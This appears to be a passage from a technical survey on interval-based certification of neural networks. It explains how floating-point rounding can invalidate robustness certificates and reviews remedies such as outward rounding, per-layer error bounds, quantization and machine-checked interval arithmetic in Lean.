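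Those settings come from an experiment on detecting hate speech in tweets. The team trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons on 500 examples, using numerical summaries from small language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. Across this and simpler tasks, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other proven bounds and about as tight as popular numerical estimates, one of which repeatedly underestimated the true gap.

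The theorem bounds the average gap over data sets. The paper's bound on the gap for a particular network is much looser. A smaller bound doesn't always mean better generalization. For example, tighter clipping may lower the bound just by making the intervals less loose.

### Choosing the box before the update

Abstract gradient training starts from a training procedure and finds the weights it could reach. The safe updates of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, described in the previous section, instead start from a required accuracy and find a box of safe weights. The two approaches could be combined. If every weight that an update could reach lies in the safe box, the updated weights don't need to be clipped.

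The search for a safe box widens the weight intervals by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows whenever the guaranteed accuracy falls below the requirement. In one test the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task had appeared early. The method therefore saves boxes throughout the search, certifies each one separately, and updates the weights using the box that is closest to the proposed weights or gives the lowest loss on the new data. After several tasks, the weights must stay within the overlap of all the tasks' boxes.

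Depth also limits this method. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet18, an 18-layer network, the team trained the whole network on the first task but only its final linear layer on the later ones.

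## Does an interval certificate hold in floating-point arithmetic?

Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic largely to keep track of rounding errors, but common IBP code doesn't account for them. The code uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to the nearest number the format can store, so it may round an upper bound down or a lower bound up. The soundness proof for IBP assumes exact real numbers, so strictly speaking it covers neither the code that computes the bounds nor the code that runs the network.

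Rounding errors are usually far too small to matter, but researchers have exploited them to obtain false certificates from leading verifiers. Deep learning is also moving to lower-precision number formats, where these errors are larger.

### An upper bound that is too low

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. For a simple example, suppose a computer holds only three. Starting at 1, it can store 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on. It can also store small numbers such as 0.004 exactly.

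A neuron adds six inputs. One lies in [0, 1] and the other five lie in [0, 0.004], so the exact maximum is 1.02. Suppose the code for the upper bound starts with the largest input. It computes 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. The same happens with each of the other four inputs, so the computed upper bound is 1.00.

Suppose the network adds the small inputs first. They sum to 0.02, and adding 1.00 gives 1.02, which is above the verifier's upper bound of 1.00. If the margin is 1.01 minus this output, the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.01 and certifies the label, but the margin can be −0.01.

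The same thing happens in 32-bit arithmetic on a smaller scale. The next representable number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives 1 again. After 1,000 such additions the computed sum is still 1, which is too low by about 0.00006.

### The order of summation

A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units and combines the partial results. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the size of the layer and the hardware. Some convolution algorithms, such as Winograd's, rearrange the calculation to use fewer multiplications. Even on one machine, IBP code may add terms in a different order from the network, because it separates positive weights from negative ones or computes a centre and a radius.

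Rounding to nearest would be safe if the code for the bounds performed exactly the same operations as the network, in the same order. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order, so the end points would still give the smallest and largest rounded outputs. Hwang and colleagues define intervals this way for their approximation theorem on floating-point networks. Such bounds hold for one program, but may fail for exact arithmetic or for the same network on another machine.

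### Outward rounding

The classical remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, adding the largest input first now gives 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05. This upper bound is higher than necessary but still valid, since the exact maximum is 1.02. In 32-bit arithmetic, the extra width is usually tiny.

Rounding outwards takes more computation, because the lower and upper ends need different rounding. The interval matrix product described earlier needed four ordinary products instead of three. Lack of software support is probably the bigger obstacle. Tang, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) note that mainstream programming languages have no interval arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch, in which many researchers write their verifiers, doesn't let the user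 control the rounding direction. The verifier PyRAT therefore rounds outwards on ordinary processors but loses this guarantee on GPUs.

ReLU needs no rounding, but smooth activations need it. Evaluating tanh at both ends of an interval does not give a rigorous bound, because the computed values of tanh contain errors. TorchLean's *Arb vs IEEE32Exec interval tutorial* takes a rigorous enclosure from Arb, a separate library, and rounds it outwards.

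Outward rounding gives sound bounds on the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's outputs can still fall outside them. If the five small inputs in the example can go up to 0.006, the exact maximum is 1.03. A verifier that adds the small inputs first gets exactly 1.03, so outward rounding leaves the bound there. A network that starts with the largest input rounds 1.006 to 1.01, then 1.016 to 1.02, and ends at 1.05.

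| Each small input | Exact sum | Rounded to nearest, largest first | Rounded to nearest, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.006 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

A certificate for the deployed network therefore has to fix the order of operations or allow for every order the hardware might use.

### False certificates from real verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They looked for certified images whose perturbation box contained another image that PyTorch misclassified. They used small convolutional networks, with a perturbation radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they took 32 certified images and dimmed them until MIPVerify could only just certify them. The table shows how many of the 32 images they found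 a counterexample for, using each of five ways of computing the same convolutions.

| Convolution code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 false certificates in 320 attempts. Winograd's algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, produced the most. In 18 cases the network misclassified the worst image that MIPVerify had found, with no further search. The largest positive margin that the search overcame was 0.00032.

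An exact verifier certifies an image as long as its true margin is above zero, so an attacker can dim the image to bring the margin as close to zero as they like without losing the certificate. Looser methods stop certifying before the margin reaches zero. When Jia and Rinard ran CROWN on the MNIST images, it certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the dimmed ones.

Intervals should usually be safer still in this respect, because they are usually looser. In the worked example, IBP stops certifying at an epsilon of 0.75, where the true minimum of the margin is 1.5. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes this network's margin by less than a millionth. An exact verifier keeps certifying up to an epsilon of 1.5, where the true minimum is zero and any rounding error could matter.

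Interval training reduces this slack by tightening the bounds. Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a tau of 0.977 has slack of only about 2.3% of the computed radius. If that radius is 1, the slack is 0.023, which is still about 70 times the largest margin that Jia and Rinard overcame.

None of this protects a user whose attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that never switches on in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off and certified the label, but rounding errors switched it on and changed the label in all five convolution implementations. A designer could do the same to IBP with a neuron like the six-input one, because its exact interval bounds leave no margin for rounding error.

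In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network so that a complete verifier missed it. The designer of such a network can magnify the errors with large weights. In 2025, another team built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier the team tested was vulnerable. The team also proved that sound interval analysis of the theoretical network does not guarantee how the deployed one behaves.

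The problem also affects recent tools. Tsao and Talbot report that several leading verifiers wrongly returned "safe" on a benchmark from the 2025 verification competition.

### Adding an error term to each layer

Directed rounding accounts for rounding errors in calculating the bounds, but not for those in the deployed network. A verifier can include the network's errors by widening each layer's box by the largest rounding error possible in that layer.

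Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For an affine layer with n inputs, define

h = (n + 1)u / (1 − (n + 1)u).

A standard result in numerical analysis says that the computed layer differs from Wz + b by at most h(|W||z| + |b|), whatever the order of the additions, provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. Every z in a box with centre c and radius r satisfies |z| ≤ |c| + r, so the affine rule becomes

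new radius = |W|r + h(|W|(|c| + r) + |b|).

The code must also round these bounds outwards. The formula covers ordinary sums in any order, but Winograd's algorithm computes different intermediate values, so it needs its own error bound.

Suppose there are 500 inputs near 1, with weights of size 0.05 and no constant term. With an input radius of 0.1, the perturbation contributes 2.5 to the new radius and rounding contributes about 0.0008, or 0.03% as much. At a radius of 1/255, rounding contributes about 0.8% as much as the perturbation. Later layers propagate this extra width like any other uncertainty, so it grows quickly in a network whose boxes grow quickly.

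TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* states the last step as a general rule. If the exact network's margin is at least δ and the 32-bit calculation is off by less than δ, the 32-bit margin is positive too. In the worked example with epsilon at 0.74, IBP's lower bound is 0.04, far larger than the possible error of a millionth.

Jia and Rinard warn against informal safety margins, such as verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Without a proven bound on the rounding error, nobody knows whether that margin is large enough. The layer formula gives such a bound for the operations it covers.

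### Changing the arithmetic or verifying the program

Another repair is to make the network's arithmetic exact. Jia and Rinard suggest requiring every activation to be a multiple of some step s and every weight a multiple of a step t, so that exact sums of their products are multiples of st. If every implementation has an error of less than st/2, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of st recovers the exact sum. The order of the additions then no longer matters, and the verifier and the network compute the same result. However, the quantized network is a different network, which someone has to train and verify in that form.

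Exact solvers that compute with fractions would remove rounding errors from the verifier. But they would verify a network evaluated in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard know of no deep learning library that evaluates networks this way.

A more direct approach is to treat neural network verification as a software problem and analyse the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Logic solvers can in principle represent every floating-point operation exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that those used for neural networks avoid this because it is too slow.

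Low-level GPU code may also contain ordinary bugs. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, describes a tool that checks this code in the proof language Lean. It proved 83 of 149 GPU routines correct and found 38 bugs.

Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, computes with outward-rounded intervals on a GPU and splits boxes that remain undecided. It also uses each equation in both directions. For example, given x = y + z, it bounds x from y and z, then tightens y using x − z. If a box remains undecided when its width reaches one millionth, JET discards it as unknown rather than safe. Tsao and Talbot tested JET on a single benchmark and describe their results as preliminary.

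### Machine-checked intervals in Lean

Even a verifier that rounds correctly on paper may contain programming errors. A proof assistant can rule out such errors in the parts it covers. The soundness proof for IBP in TorchLean, mentioned earlier, assumed exact arithmetic, but the project also has a formal treatment of rounding. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* distinguishes four kinds of arithmetic:

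- exact real numbers
- real numbers rounded to the 32-bit grid, for proofs about error
- an executable model of 32-bit numbers, including infinities and invalid results
- the arithmetic of the actual hardware and its libraries.

Lean contains definitions of all but the hardware arithmetic. Its agreement with the formal model remains an assumption.

The rounding proofs rely on FloatLib, a companion library. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, one FloatLib command takes the code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error for every standard floating-point format. The project also includes a bound on the rounding error of a transformer block, given bounds on the weights and on the exact intermediate values.

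In late 2026, FloatLib's developers tested the library on eleven benchmarks written by other people. George reports in *So, how fast is numerical computation in Lean?* that a single interval command proved 281 of the 291 statements in the LLM2Cert collection. The library also proved all 39,994 tests in a standard collection for individual floating-point operations. It did less well on nonlinear real arithmetic.

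These results are good evidence that the basic arithmetic is correct and fast enough to use inside proofs, but they don't show that the method can certify a large image classifier. In the earlier MNIST tests, TorchLean's IBP proved none of 30 robustness problems, and better rounding doesn't fix bounds that are too loose.

Other projects provide similar foundations. Because Lean's proofs cannot rely on its built-in floating-point type, *Conservative interval arithmetic in Lean* implements floating-point numbers in software and rounds every operation up or down. LeanCert uses checked intervals to prove inequalities, including some with logarithms and exponentials. *Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification* (Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell, 2024) applies verified intervals to programs in general.

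### When rounding matters

Rounding probably has no visible effect on the certified accuracies in earlier sections. Suppose the computed lower bounds on the margins of 10,000 test images are spread evenly between −5 and 5. The expected number of bounds between 0 and 0.00001 is 0.01, so even a rounding error of 0.00001 would be unlikely to produce one false certificate. By comparison, certified accuracy varies by dozens of images between training runs.

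This estimate assumes ordinary images, a network from a trusted source and 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker who can choose inputs can look for the rare ones whose margins are almost zero, which is mainly a problem for exact verifiers. An attacker who supplies the network can defeat any fixed threshold because, as Jia and Rinard point out, multiplying the scores by 10⁷ turns a rounding error into a margin of ordinary size. Anyone who relies on a certificate to accept a network from an untrusted source therefore needs a verifier with proven error bounds for the code that will run.

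Low precision is likely to affect more people. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, describe how deep learning has made 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit formats steadily more common. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, a single rounding can change a number by up to 1/256 of its size. For a pixel with a brightness between 0.5 and 1, the change can reach 1/512, about half the perturbation radius in benchmarks that use 1/255. A certificate for the 32-bit version of a network therefore doesn't automatically hold for a bfloat16 version. The verifier has to include the rounded weights and the rounding between layers in its intervals.
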